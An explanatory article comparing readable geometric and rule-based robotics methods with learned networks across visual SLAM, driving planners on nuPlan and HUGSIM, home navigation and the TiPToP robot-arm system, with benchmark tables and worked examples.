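Most places have no markers, so a robot must rely on distinctive points in its surroundings. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimates the camera's path while building a map of such points. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used geometric system, finds corners in each image and describes the area around each one with a short string of bits. It assumes the camera keeps moving at the same speed, predicts where each mapped point should appear next, and searches near that position for a corner with a similar string.

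The matches then determine the geometry. Let **X**ⱼ be the estimated 3D position of point j, and let Rᵢ and **t**ᵢ be the rotation and shift that express it from the viewpoint of image i. The function π projects a 3D position onto the image, and **u**ᵢⱼ is the pixel where the program actually found the point. The total reprojection error is

E = Σ ‖**u**ᵢⱼ − π(Rᵢ**X**ⱼ + **t**ᵢ)‖²,

summed over all matches. Suppose the focal length is 400 pixels and a point lies 2 metres ahead of the camera and 0.5 metres to the right. It should appear 400 × 0.5 / 2 = 100 pixels right of the image centre. If the program wrongly places the camera 5 centimetres too far to the left, it expects the point at 400 × 0.55 / 2 = 110 pixels, which is an error of 10. A step called bundle adjustment changes the camera poses and point positions together until E is as small as possible. In practice it also limits the influence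 of matches with very large errors.

An engineer can list the matches behind any pose and see which ones disagree with it. But the pose is only as good as the matches, which depend on surfaces with enough texture, points that stay still, and fairly smooth camera motion.

Wulfmeier (2018), in *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots*, explains why localisation kept its geometric methods after object recognition had moved to deep learning. Projection follows exact equations, which a network can at best learn to approximate. No exact equation can decide whether two image patches show the same corner, so programmers rely on rules of thumb, which a network has more room to improve on.

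### Replacing only the matching

In *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?*, Cioffi and Scaramuzza (2026) tested almost exactly this division by comparing ORB-SLAM3 with three learned systems. In DROID-SLAM, a network predicts how each part of the image has moved and how reliable each prediction is. Bundle adjustment then turns the predictions into camera poses, and the two steps repeat. DPVO does the same with a small number of image patches, and DPV-SLAM adds a way to recognise places the camera has already visited. All three therefore keep a geometric core. Earlier networks such as DeepVO, which calculated the camera's motion directly from images, often failed in surroundings unlike their training data.

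Cioffi and Scaramuzza also built a hybrid that uses ORB-SLAM3 but takes the matches, and each match's weight in bundle adjustment, from DROID-SLAM's network. The table gives the average position error in metres on some of their 25 sequences, which come from a simulator and a real racing drone.

| Sequence | ORB-SLAM3 | DROID-SLAM | DPVO | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, small movements | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
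| Simulated, near darkness | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Simulated, underwater with fish | Lost track | 0.90 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| Simulated, large movements | Lost track | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Drone, indoors, camera forward | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Drone, indoors, camera tilted to the floor | Lost track | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Drone, outdoors, fast | Lost track | 2.34 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

ORB-SLAM3 lost track in 13 of the 25 sequences, but it was more accurate than DROID-SLAM on all four of the drone flights it completed. So the geometric system isn't generally less accurate, but it fails abruptly when the camera moves too fast for its search or sees mostly bare floor.

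The hybrid lost track only twice, both times because the drone's camera had dropped two frames in a row. Across the drone flights its average error was 0.63 metres, compared with 1.08 for DPV-SLAM, 1.38 for DPVO and 2.87 for DROID-SLAM. On the simulated sequences it did slightly worse than DROID-SLAM and DPVO. The networks in all three had trained on other data from the same simulator. Since the hybrid changes little in ORB-SLAM3 besides the matches and their weights, most of ORB-SLAM3's failures must come from its hand-written matching. An engineer can still inspect each match in the hybrid but cannot see why the network made it.

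Newer learned systems have gone further. *MASt3R-SLAM* (2024) uses a network pretrained to reconstruct 3D shape from pairs of images. It averages an error of 4.1 centimetres on a standard set of drone flights without being given the camera's calibration, although its developers corrected the lens distortion beforehand. On another benchmark, ETH3D-SLAM, *FoundationSLAM* (2025) reports an average error of 6.9 centimetres for its own system, 8.6 for MASt3R-SLAM, 13.5 for ORB-SLAM3 and 17.1 for DROID-SLAM. ORB-SLAM3 has a smaller average error than DROID-SLAM but a much worse score (16.7 against 22.3) on a measure that combines results over many error limits. This is probably because its average error excludes sequences on which it loses track.

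### Plain walls and moving people

Low texture and moving objects often occur together indoors. Xue (2026) varied them separately in *Does Dynamic-Point Filtering Help When Texture Is Scarce?*, using ORB-SLAM2, the predecessor of ORB-SLAM3, in two simulated rooms. The camera followed the same path of about 6 metres each time, while Xue faded the surface patterns in four stages and added walking human-sized figures. The table shows the median position error in centimetres with a stereo camera.

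| Corners per image on static surfaces | One walking figure | Three walking figures |
|---|---|---|
| 326 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 151 | 1.7 | 48 |
| 39 | 68 | 164 |
| 29 | 95 | 245 |

One person walking through a richly textured room barely affected accuracy, because static points far outnumbered the moving ones. When the walls were faded, the same person raised the error to 68 centimetres, since the system partly tracked the person instead of the room. In the plainest empty rooms, ORB-SLAM2 did not start in any of 60 runs. It needs more than 500 corners to start, and its own, more sensitive corner detector found fewer than 300. Adding people allowed it to start, but only because their patterned clothes supplied the missing corners.

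A hand-written filter can remove moving points, for example by checking whether something now stands in front of a surface already in the map. With a depth camera, full texture and three walking figures, such a filter reduced the error from 55 centimetres to 2.7. In the plainest rooms, the same filter removed points the system needed, and only one run succeeded. Most of the other differences between filters were too uncertain to interpret. The tests used two simulated rooms with rigid figures, so they can't show how large the errors would be in a real home.

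Real recordings show the same pattern. *SR-SLAM* (2025) reports that ORB-SLAM3 lost track completely in four sequences with moving people or objects, with errors from 0.35 to more than 1.4 metres. *DROID-SLAM in the Wild* (2026) reports an average error of 4.9 centimetres for DROID-SLAM on one set of such recordings, although that system has no special treatment for moving objects either. The sequences differ, so these numbers don't give the exact gap between the two systems. *Deep Learning-Powered Visual SLAM Aimed at Assisting Visually Impaired Navigation* (2025) reports that a learned system kept tracking in simulated rooms with large bare walls where ORB-SLAM3 got lost.

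Some SLAM systems use a neural object detector to find things that might move and ignore any points on them. *Dynamic Visual SLAM using a General 3D Prior* (2025) includes DynaSLAM and DDN-SLAM in this group and calls their detectors closed-world. Such systems don't require a static scene, but they need a complete list of the kinds of objects that move. If the list contains only people, the system treats a table that someone is carrying as static.

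### Decision trees that read object positions

A finished list of objects also makes it possible to write readable rules for choosing actions. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network already trained on a task. The tree controls the game or robot for a while, the program records what the network would have done in each situation, and the tree trains on those actions. Training gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would do more harm. In a version of the video game Pong that supplied quantities such as the ball's position instead of the screen image, the tree played as well as the network. For a simplified version of the game, Bastani and his colleagues proved that their tree would never lose.

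If the list gives the horizontal distance from the paddle to the ball, a tree needs only two tests, and so three leaves, to choose between moving left, moving right and staying put. Now suppose its input is pixels, with the ball somewhere in one row of 80 pixels and the paddle in another. A tree that first locates the ball and then checks which side of it the paddle is on has 1,720 leaves. If the ball can be in any of 100 rows, the tree has 172,000 leaves and still doesn't account for the ball's direction and speed.

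A decision tree trained to imitate a neural network has better answers to copy, but it still has to test individual pixels, which is what made single trees so inaccurate on small colour photographs. In Pong, a few lines of code can find the ball because it always has the same shape and colour. A robot in a kitchen has no equally simple way to find the objects around it.

### Three robots in unfamiliar homes

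If transparent methods depend on prepared settings, they should do badly in an unfamiliar home. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested a wheeled robot in six homes it had never seen, without maps or markers. The robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. Each of three control systems made 60 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within one metre of the right kind of object after no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions.

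The systems differed mainly in how much they left to learned networks:

| | Classical | Modular | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Network | Same network | Same network |
| Finding its own position | Laser geometry | Laser geometry | Laser geometry |
| Remembering the home | Map with object labels | Map with object labels | Network's internal memory |
| Deciding where to search | Nearest unexplored area | Second network | Network |
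| Choosing each movement | Route-planning algorithm | Route-planning algorithm | Same network as above |
| Success in simulation | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Success in homes | 80% | 90% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues tried four versions of the end-to-end system in one real home and chose the one that did best there for the full study. That version's success rate fell by about half, from 48% in simulation to 23% in the full study. The 77% simulation score in the paper's summary belongs to a different version, which failed all ten of its attempts in that home.

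Gervet and colleagues attribute the fall to another domain gap, the difference between simulated and real images. An object detector trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on them and 0.10 on real ones. The classical and modular systems could use a detector trained on real photographs, and their later stages worked from a map that looked much the same in simulation and in a home. The end-to-end system used that detector too, but it also took in the raw colour and depth images.

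The classical system scored 80% in homes nobody had prepared, using a readable map, search rule and route planner. But those parts relied on a black-box network, Mask R-CNN, to turn the images into labelled objects, and the task was limited to six types that the network knew. The 80% therefore doesn't show that readable methods can work without a prepared setting. None of the three systems used readable rules to recognise objects, and the results for trees and linear models on photographs suggest that such a system would have done far worse.

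The idea therefore holds for recognising objects in images, but not for mapping and route planning, as long as a network names the objects. Replacing the readable search rule with a second network raised successes from 48 to 54 out of 60, a small difference for a study of this size. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) still cites the study as evidence that modular robots do better than end-to-end ones outside simulation, although it adds no new measurements and end-to-end systems have changed a good deal since 2022.

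The homes did not guarantee the accurate depth measurements that the mapping rules assume. Depth errors caused six of the classical robot's 12 failures. Noise closed off doorways on the map, and a mirror or a television screen produced false distance readings. Of the other six failures, three came from wrong object labels and three from poor searching. Depth errors also caused five of the modular robot's six failures.

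## Readable planning on top of learned perception

In the home navigation study, a network identified the objects, and a readable map and route planner handled navigation. Many robots and self-driving cars divide the work this way. Networks turn camera images into a description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions, masks and probable movements. An explicit planner then chooses actions using search, rules or a hand-written objective function. Such planners have often matched or beaten learned ones, although the best results now come from combining the two.

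Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for a plastic bag. Its log contains the entry "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left at 1 metre a second", followed by the paths the planner considered and the reason it rejected each one. An engineer can see that the planner responded sensibly to a false detection, and can confirm this by correcting the entry and running the planner again. But the engineer cannot tell from the log why the network classified the bag as a pedestrian.

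The description also limits what the planner can use. If it has no entry for a driver waving the car through, the planner can't respond to the wave. A learned planner inside an end-to-end model may pick up such details from the network's features, but people can't read those features. Hand-written rules use each number only for its stated meaning, so they can't exploit information hidden in it. This is an advantage over the concept layer in Motional's car, which had learned to pass on whatever helped it copy the original planner.

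### Driving with true positions and a map

The most widely used test of driving planners, nuPlan, does not test perception. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). A perception system labelled the other road users afterwards, using earlier and later parts of each recording, so its labels are more accurate than any a car could produce while driving. The simulator treats these labels as the true positions and also gives the planner a detailed map.

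Each closed-loop test lasts 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the reactive version, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and its distance s to the vehicle in front:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²).

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, s* the safe distance, and δ a constant. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, s* = 20 m and δ = 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 40 m behind another, accelerates at about 0.55 m/s². If the distance shrinks to 10 m, the acceleration becomes about −3.2 m/s², so the car brakes hard.

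The formula can also drive the tested car. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built around it, works as follows:

1. Search the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination, and take the line down their centre.
2. Forecast the other road users by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
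3. Propose 15 trajectories. They combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, one metre to its left and one metre to its right.
4. Simulate four seconds of each proposal, including the small errors the car makes when it follows a planned path.
5. Score the results and choose the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, brake as in an emergency.

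The scoring closely resembles nuPlan's own, which multiplies a weighted average by penalties for serious faults:

score = penalties × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 4 · speed limit + 2 · comfort) / 16.

A collision that is the car's own fault usually sets the penalty to 0, and so does leaving the road. If another car edges out of a parking space ahead, four of the proposals might score as follows.

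| Speed and position | Penalty | Time to collision | Progress | Speed limit | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, centre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100%, 1 m left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 60%, 1 m left | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 40%, centre | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The planner would slow the car to 60% and move it left. A person can check every number in the table and work out that the car would have kept its full speed if the weight for time to collision had been below 2 instead of 5.

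### Why the learned planners of 2023 lost

Dauner and colleagues compared PDM-Closed with learned planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| IDM alone | Rules | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 |

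Even the formula from 2000 beat every learned planner in the comparison at driving. Those planners had learned to predict what a human driver did next, and most were good at it. But a small error puts the car slightly to one side of where the human would have been, the next prediction starts from there, and after a few seconds the car may be in a situation that never occurred in training. Dauner and colleagues also built a small network, PDM-Open, to show that predicting well doesn't ensure driving well. It scored 86 out of 100 at predicting human trajectories, the best of any planner they tested and far above PDM-Closed's 42, but only 50 and 54 in the two driving tests.

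Planners that learn by imitation can perform much worse when conditions differ slightly from their training data. When Karnchanachari and colleagues trained Urban Driver only on Las Vegas data, its score with reactive traffic was 57 there and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A planner that uses a rule to follow the centre line on the map doesn't need retraining to switch sides.

PDM-Closed also benefited from a scoring function that nearly copied the benchmark's, an advantage few learned planners had. This is unlikely to explain most of its lead, because a textbook planner with its own cost function later scored 90 on the same scenarios, although its designer had tuned the weights on other nuPlan scenarios. PDM-Closed's parts each contributed a few points. Its score with reactive traffic fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways positions, to 88 without the choice of speeds,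 and to 86 without forecasts.

More importantly, the tests of PDM-Closed never included a missed pedestrian or an outdated map. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that a real car may lack both the map and the precise perception their planner relies on.

### Traffic that follows similar rules

In reactive tests, the other cars follow IDM, the same formula PDM-Closed is built on. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that this might give the plain IDM planner an unfair advantage, and the concern also applies to PDM-Closed. An advantage of this kind can't fully explain PDM-Closed's results, since it did just as well when the other cars replayed recordings. But replayed cars are also unrealistic, because they never make room for the car being tested.

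*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests the objection by replacing the formula with a network trained to drive vehicles as people do. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table compares scores in the two kinds of reactive traffic on a random set of scenarios and on Test14-Hard, a set of difficult ones.

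| Driver | Random, rule-based traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, rule-based traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

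The last row supports the objection best. Human drives scored 94 in the new traffic but only 76 in the old, mainly because the old simulated cars did not respond to them as real drivers had. In the new traffic, PDM-Closed keeps a small lead on the random scenarios but falls 8 points behind Diffusion-Planner on the hard ones. Diffusion-Planner and the new traffic model are similar kinds of network, which might now favour the learned side, but PlanTF is a different kind and gained even more.

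Test14-Hard is also especially hard on PDM-Closed, because its makers selected scenarios in which that planner does badly. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these failures come from simple omissions. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and it chooses its route only once, at the start. The paper's rule-based planner, RAD, searches the map again at every step, considers neighbouring lanes, and relaxes some traffic rules when the road is blocked. It also tries typical manoeuvres taken from recorded human driving.

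These additions raised the score on Test14-Hard from 75.2 to 80.5 with rule-based traffic. On interPlan, which adds obstacles such as crashed cars and construction zones, the score rose from 42 to 72, while the best learned planner in the comparison reached 40. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric and does not require a deeper understanding of the situation. They did not test RAD with learned traffic, so it is unclear how much of its advantage it would keep there.

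### Hybrids in the lead

The best scores on ordinary nuPlan scenarios now come from hybrids, in which a network proposes trajectories and readable rules check or choose among them. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a mostly learned planner. At every step, a rule rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds. Mosaic then uses a hand-written score to choose the better of the remaining trajectories, and the car brakes if none remain.

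| Planner | Type | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |

GIGAFLOW learned by driving against copies of itself in simulation, without human examples. It beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic and comes within half a point of Mosaic, so the weakness of learned planners in 2023 came largely from imitating human drivers. All these scores are close to the maximum, and the simulated traffic in the reactive tests again follows the IDM formula.

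Most of Mosaic's safety comes from its checking rule. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* each caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios when they used their own checks. Mosaic caused 16 with its stricter check and stronger emergency brake, and 40 without them. Le Large and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash. Mosaic's check worked almost equally well with either planner alone, which suggests that a short readable rule can make a black-box planner safer without replacing it.

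Choosing between the planners improved the driving in other ways. The two proposals scored the same in 53% of steps, and in those cases the system used FlowDrive*'s by default. PDM-Closed's scored higher in 29% of steps and FlowDrive*'s in 19%. An engineer can look up which trajectory the system chose and why it rejected the other, but can't see why FlowDrive*'s network proposed a particular trajectory.

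Adding a network doesn't always help much. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54, well above either of its parts but far below the 72 that RAD reached with rules alone. Combining RAD with a language-model planner raised its score only to 74.

### Sixteen textbook planners on a network's perception

All these comparisons give the planner accurate object positions, so they don't show whether readable planning still works when a network has to find the objects. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) tested this with UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023. UniAD has separate modules that track road users, forecast their movements and mark the drivable road. A learned planner uses these modules' internal features to choose a path.

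Look froze UniAD and replaced only its planner. The new planners received the objects, six-second forecasts and road masks, along with the car's own motion and a command such as "left", but no map. Like UniAD's planner, they returned six points for the car to follow over the next three seconds.

Each of the sixteen planners combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to turn it into a timed trajectory. The simplest path-finding method follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* searches a grid of half-metre squares for the best route around stationary objects, while hybrid A* builds its route only from short arcs that a car can drive and checks that the whole vehicle fits. RRT* grows a tree of random path segments towards the goal.

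A lattice planner compares a fixed set of smooth candidate trajectories. An optimiser adjusts steering and acceleration step by step to reduce a penalty for discomfort, wrong speed, distance from the path and closeness to other road users. A speed search keeps the path fixed and selects only the speed along it. The dynamic window method selects one of the arcs the car could follow from its current speed.

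The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives in 3D and produces new camera images as the car moves. Its 436 scenarios range from easy ones with no added cars to extreme ones in which other cars try to intercept the tested car (*PlanWAM*, 2026). A run's score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by the average of a second score that covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. A car that drives perfectly for 30% of the route and then crashes therefore scores at most 30 out of 100.

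UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The textbook planners scored as follows.

| Path | Lattice | Optimiser | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the road | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen combinations beat the learned planner and seven did worse. Most differences are small, and only six of the gains and two of the losses exceed two standard errors. Hybrid A* with the optimiser did best, gaining 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4, and a second combination gained nearly as much. Picking the best of sixteen exaggerates its advantage, but only a little. Look had set the planners' weights on other recordings and did no tuning in HUGSIM.

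Making the decision readable did not reduce performance in this test, and the better textbook planners improved it. The textbook planners used only the finished outputs, which might have put them at a disadvantage because UniAD's planner had access to the richer features behind those outputs. However, the features did not help enough to make up for UniAD's worse planning.

### Against newer learned models

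A newer learned model still drives better overall. *WA-JEPA* (2026) tested its own model and several others on the same 436 scenarios, and Look combined those results with the new ones. The table's last column shows the unweighted average of the four levels.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| Hybrid A* with optimiser, on UniAD | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
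| DrivoR | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |
| UniAD's own planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |

WA-JEPA also has its own perception, so the 3-point gap to it doesn't measure the performance lost by using a readable planner. The textbook planner used a perception network from 2023 and was still ahead on the hard scenarios. Nobody has combined it with a stronger network in this test. Some models can't be tested this way because they don't output a list of objects for another planner to use.

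Other published results use different versions of the simulator or different averages, so they give only a rough idea of the ranking. The highest score, 54.7, is from TerraTransfer++, a learned model that had adapted to HUGSIM's images and knew the end point of the recorded route. *Latent-WAM++* (2026), another recent learned model, scored 30.1 without any training on HUGSIM. Its average gives more weight to levels with more scenarios, and the best textbook planner would score about 41 by the same method.

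### Standing cars and attacking cars

The size of the gain depended on what the other cars did. With a stationary car in the way, the best textbook planner scored 45 and UniAD's planner scored 27. UniAD's planner hit the stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. In one scenario, the car was 20 metres ahead and UniAD's planner drove straight into it after four seconds, although UniAD's perception had detected it. The textbook planner marked the car as an obstacle and passed it on the left.

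Oncoming cars gave a similar result, 30 against 13, because the optimiser compares the car's planned position with each forecast position at every moment. But against cars that steered at the tested car, the textbook planner scored 13 and UniAD's planner 14. UniAD did not forecast the other car's turn, so the textbook planner avoided the wrong place. It also drove more slowly, so it was sometimes still in the way when the other car arrived.

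Readable planning also suffered from errors in the road masks, which often missed the branch that the route took at a junction. The textbook planner then left the route more often than UniAD's planner did. An engineer can spot the missing branch at once by drawing the mask, but fixing it means retraining the network.

Some of the gain might arise because HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. nuPlan does, and the searched paths lost points there because they cut corners through that lane. Hybrid A* with the optimiser scored 81.6 on Val14, compared with 90.0 for a lattice planner that followed the mapped route. Look doesn't report how often the winning planner used the wrong side of the road in HUGSIM.

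Slower driving alone doesn't explain the result. The textbook planner started more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres a second after one second, compared with 3.5 for UniAD's planner. But it gained almost 15 points in the scenarios where the two speeds were similar and only 4 where it was much slower.

### Which crashes were the planner's fault

Replacing only the planner also helps identify the cause of a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception network, so the network had supplied enough information for a safe drive. Look attributes these 31 crashes to the learned planner.

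The remaining 151 crashes can't all be blamed on perception. In 131 of them, the textbook planner also hit a car, but a better planner might have avoided it, or the scenario might have made a crash unavoidable. In the other 20, the textbook planner neither hit a car nor finished the route. Separating the causes would require running the same planners with the simulator's true object positions, which Look names as future work.

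The 31 cases are also slightly less certain than they seem. Both planners used the same network, but it soon received different images for each planner because the cameras move with the car. A car that starts more slowly or further to the right may get a clearer view of an obstacle, so in some of the 31 cases the network may have given the textbook planner a better description than it gave UniAD's planner.

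### From an instruction to a grasp

Robot arms can divide the work in the same way. TiPToP, which Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, assembled from existing networks and an explicit planner, picks up and moves objects according to a spoken-style instruction such as "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". It had no training on robot data. For that instruction, it proceeds as follows:

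1. A camera on the wrist takes one pair of images. A network estimates the distance to every point, and another proposes ways to grasp what is there.
2. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model, names and boxes the relevant objects. It also turns the instruction into a formal goal: one packet on the left tray and one on the right.
3. A segmentation network marks each object's pixels, and the program wraps the matching 3D points in a simple closed shape.
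4. The planner lists possible sequences of actions, such as "pick up the left packet, place it on the left tray". For each sequence, it searches for grasps, positions and arm movements that avoid collisions.
5. The arm carries out the whole plan without looking again.

In the cracker task, a drinks can blocked every grasp of the left packet, so the short plans failed and the planner found a longer one that moved the can first. A person can read the goal, the objects' shapes, the rejected plans and the chosen one, but the networks in the first three steps remain black boxes.

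Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, an end-to-end model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. π0.5-DROID had been trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of robot. The table shows successful attempts in 28 tabletop scenes.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractors: choose the right object among others | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
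| Semantic: for example, "pick up the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Total | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP's advantage was largest in the trials its developers ran on their own robot, where it succeeded in 28 of 40 and the other system in 9. A team at another university, which co-authored the paper but did not help build TiPToP, ran 75 trials, in which TiPToP succeeded 42 times and the other system 27. This is probably the fairest indication of how the two compare on a real table. In the other 50 trials, which were simulated, TiPToP succeeded 28 times and the other system 19.

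When both systems succeeded, TiPToP was usually faster even though it planned before moving. It put crackers on a tray in an average of 15 seconds, including 7 seconds for perception and planning, while π0.5-DROID took 32 seconds.

### Bananas and slipped grasps

A single scene accounts for TiPToP's loss on simple tasks. TiPToP never got the banana into the bin in ten attempts, while π0.5-DROID did so nine times. Without that scene, TiPToP would lead by 22 to 18. The simple closed shape from step 3 is a convex hull, the shape a tightly stretched sheet would form around the object. A convex hull has no hollows, so the planner treats the inside of the banana's curve as solid. A plan based on that shape can fail even though the camera saw the banana clearly.

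TiPToP's other common weakness is that it observes the scene only once. In a scene with red cubes, π0.5-DROID succeeded in all five attempts and TiPToP in one. If a cube slips out of the gripper, the end-to-end model detects it on the table and attempts the grasp again, while TiPToP continues its plan with an empty gripper.

Shen and colleagues ran another 173 trials with TiPToP alone and traced each of the 55 failures to one part of the system.

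| Source of the failure | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | The gripper missed the object or lost hold of it |
| Object shapes | 13 | The closed shape was too large or left out a hidden part |
| Vision-language model | 6 | It missed an object or boxed it wrongly |
| Planner | 5 | It found no workable plan in time |

The explicit planner caused only 5 of the 55 failures, so a better search would hardly help. Based on the table, developers should instead improve the grasps or let the robot look again after each grasp. They can improve the object shapes separately. A newer network that reconstructs full shapes already fits into TiPToP, but it takes about ten seconds per object on one graphics card. With an end-to-end model, developers would know that an attempt had failed but could not trace the failure to one part of the system in this way.

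The breakdown reveals less about causes inside a network. An engineer can see that the grasping network gave a high score to an unstable grip, but not why. The developers also identified the causes themselves from logs and recordings, and assigned only one to each failure even where two may have contributed.

### Household tasks in simulation

MolmoSpaces, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, gives a broader comparison. On its nine tasks of picking up and placing objects, with 1,000 attempts each, TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of attempts on average. The best end-to-end model not trained on the benchmark's own simulator data reached 41.3%, and π0.5-DROID reached 13.6%. The best model trained on such data reached 60.1%.

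The 14-point gap between TiPToP and the leading model reflects differences in both planner and training, because the leading model was trained in the simulator used for the test, while TiPToP as a whole was not trained in any environment. The gap still matters to a company that can collect data from its own setting. An end-to-end model can learn directly from those data, whereas TiPToP improves only when someone replaces or retrains one of its parts.

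TiPToP's 46.1% also came from a somewhat favorable test. The simulator supplied exact distances, which a real robot has to estimate. Shen and colleagues also left out the benchmark tasks that involve opening and closing things, since TiPToP can't yet do them. However, TiPToP used only the wrist camera, while other systems had several views.

TiPToP's lead over the models without simulator training came from tasks with complicated instructions. On plain picking, one of those models succeeded in 74% of attempts and TiPToP in 69%. When the robot had to place an object next to another, TiPToP succeeded in 38% of attempts and beat every other system on the list, including those trained in the simulator.

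### What the scene description leaves out

TiPToP needed a new term to attempt that last task. Originally, its goals could only specify that one object should be on another, and the developers had to add "near" and "holding". They also added whiteboard wiping in less than a day, by defining terms for "eraser" and "cleaned", an action that links them, and a program for the strokes. Such additions are quick to make and easy to check. But someone has to notice that a term is missing, whereas an end-to-end model may learn the behaviour from examples without a name for it.

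The description also has no entries for weight, softness or slipperiness, although these affect whether a grip holds. The grasping network may have learned to use an object's shape to account for some of them, but the planner can't reason about them. UniAD's forecasts had a similar gap, since they didn't indicate to the planner that another car might turn towards its vehicle.

Shen and colleagues propose using end-to-end models as skills that the planner can call, for example to open a drawer before TiPToP packs it. The learned skill could react when a handle slips, and a person could still read why the robot opened the drawer at that point. But to use a skill, the planner needs a description of when the skill will work and what it will achieve. Developers would have to write these conditions and effects by hand or train another model to learn them.
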